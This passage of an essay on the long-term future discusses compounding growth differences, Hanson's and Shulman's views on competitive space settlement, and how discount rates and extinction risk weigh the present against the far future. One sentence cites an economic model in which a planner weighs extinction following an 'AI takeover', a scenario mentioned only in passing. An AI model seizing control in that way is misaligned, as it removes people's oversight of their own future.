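In this example a few societies are safer than one, but ten can be safer or much more dangerous, depending on the risk of war. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out wars that spare bystanders. It also leaves out the possibility that a single world government survives but locks in a bad way of life, which is another reason to want alternatives.

### Whether the fastest grower decides the future

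Small differences in growth rates lead to very large differences in size if they last. A region with 1% of world output that grew by 3% a year, while the rest grew by 2%, would produce half of the total after about 470 years and 99% after about 940. If populations followed output, nearly everyone who ever lived might belong to the society that expanded fastest. On this view, the present unevenness hardly matters, because the bypassed and stricken regions would account for very few of those people.

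In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson applied this logic to space. Settlers who used all their resources to reach the next star would outrun those who kept some to enjoy, so competition would favour expansion over any other aim. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, replied in 2012 that a patient society with better aims could expand just as fast and use its resources for welfare later, with little loss.

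History is another reason for doubt. Britain led the industrial revolution, then the United States overtook it, and China has since grown much faster than either. A growth advantage that others can copy does not last 500 years. AI might make a lead harder to copy, and a claim on the solar system's energy could make it permanent. Even then, the patchwork could affect which society wins and what it is like. A leader used to treating weaker regions as partners, or to ignoring them, might carry that habit into a much larger future.

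How much the present counts also depends on the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after an AI takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up less than 0.3% of total value, a share that reflects the rate more than the value of later lives. At the same rate, if well-being per year stays constant, the first 30 years account for 59% of all value.

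In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner show that a family whose births replace its deaths would discount the future only for the risk of extinction. If that risk were 0.1% a year, the first 30 years would hold 3% of the total value, and the long run would matter far more than the uneven aftermath. They also conclude that halving a yearly extinction risk of 0.2% adds 500 years to humanity's expected future, but halving a risk of 2% adds only 50. The more dangerous people believe the world to be, the less they gain by halving the risk, and the more reason they have to care about conditions now.
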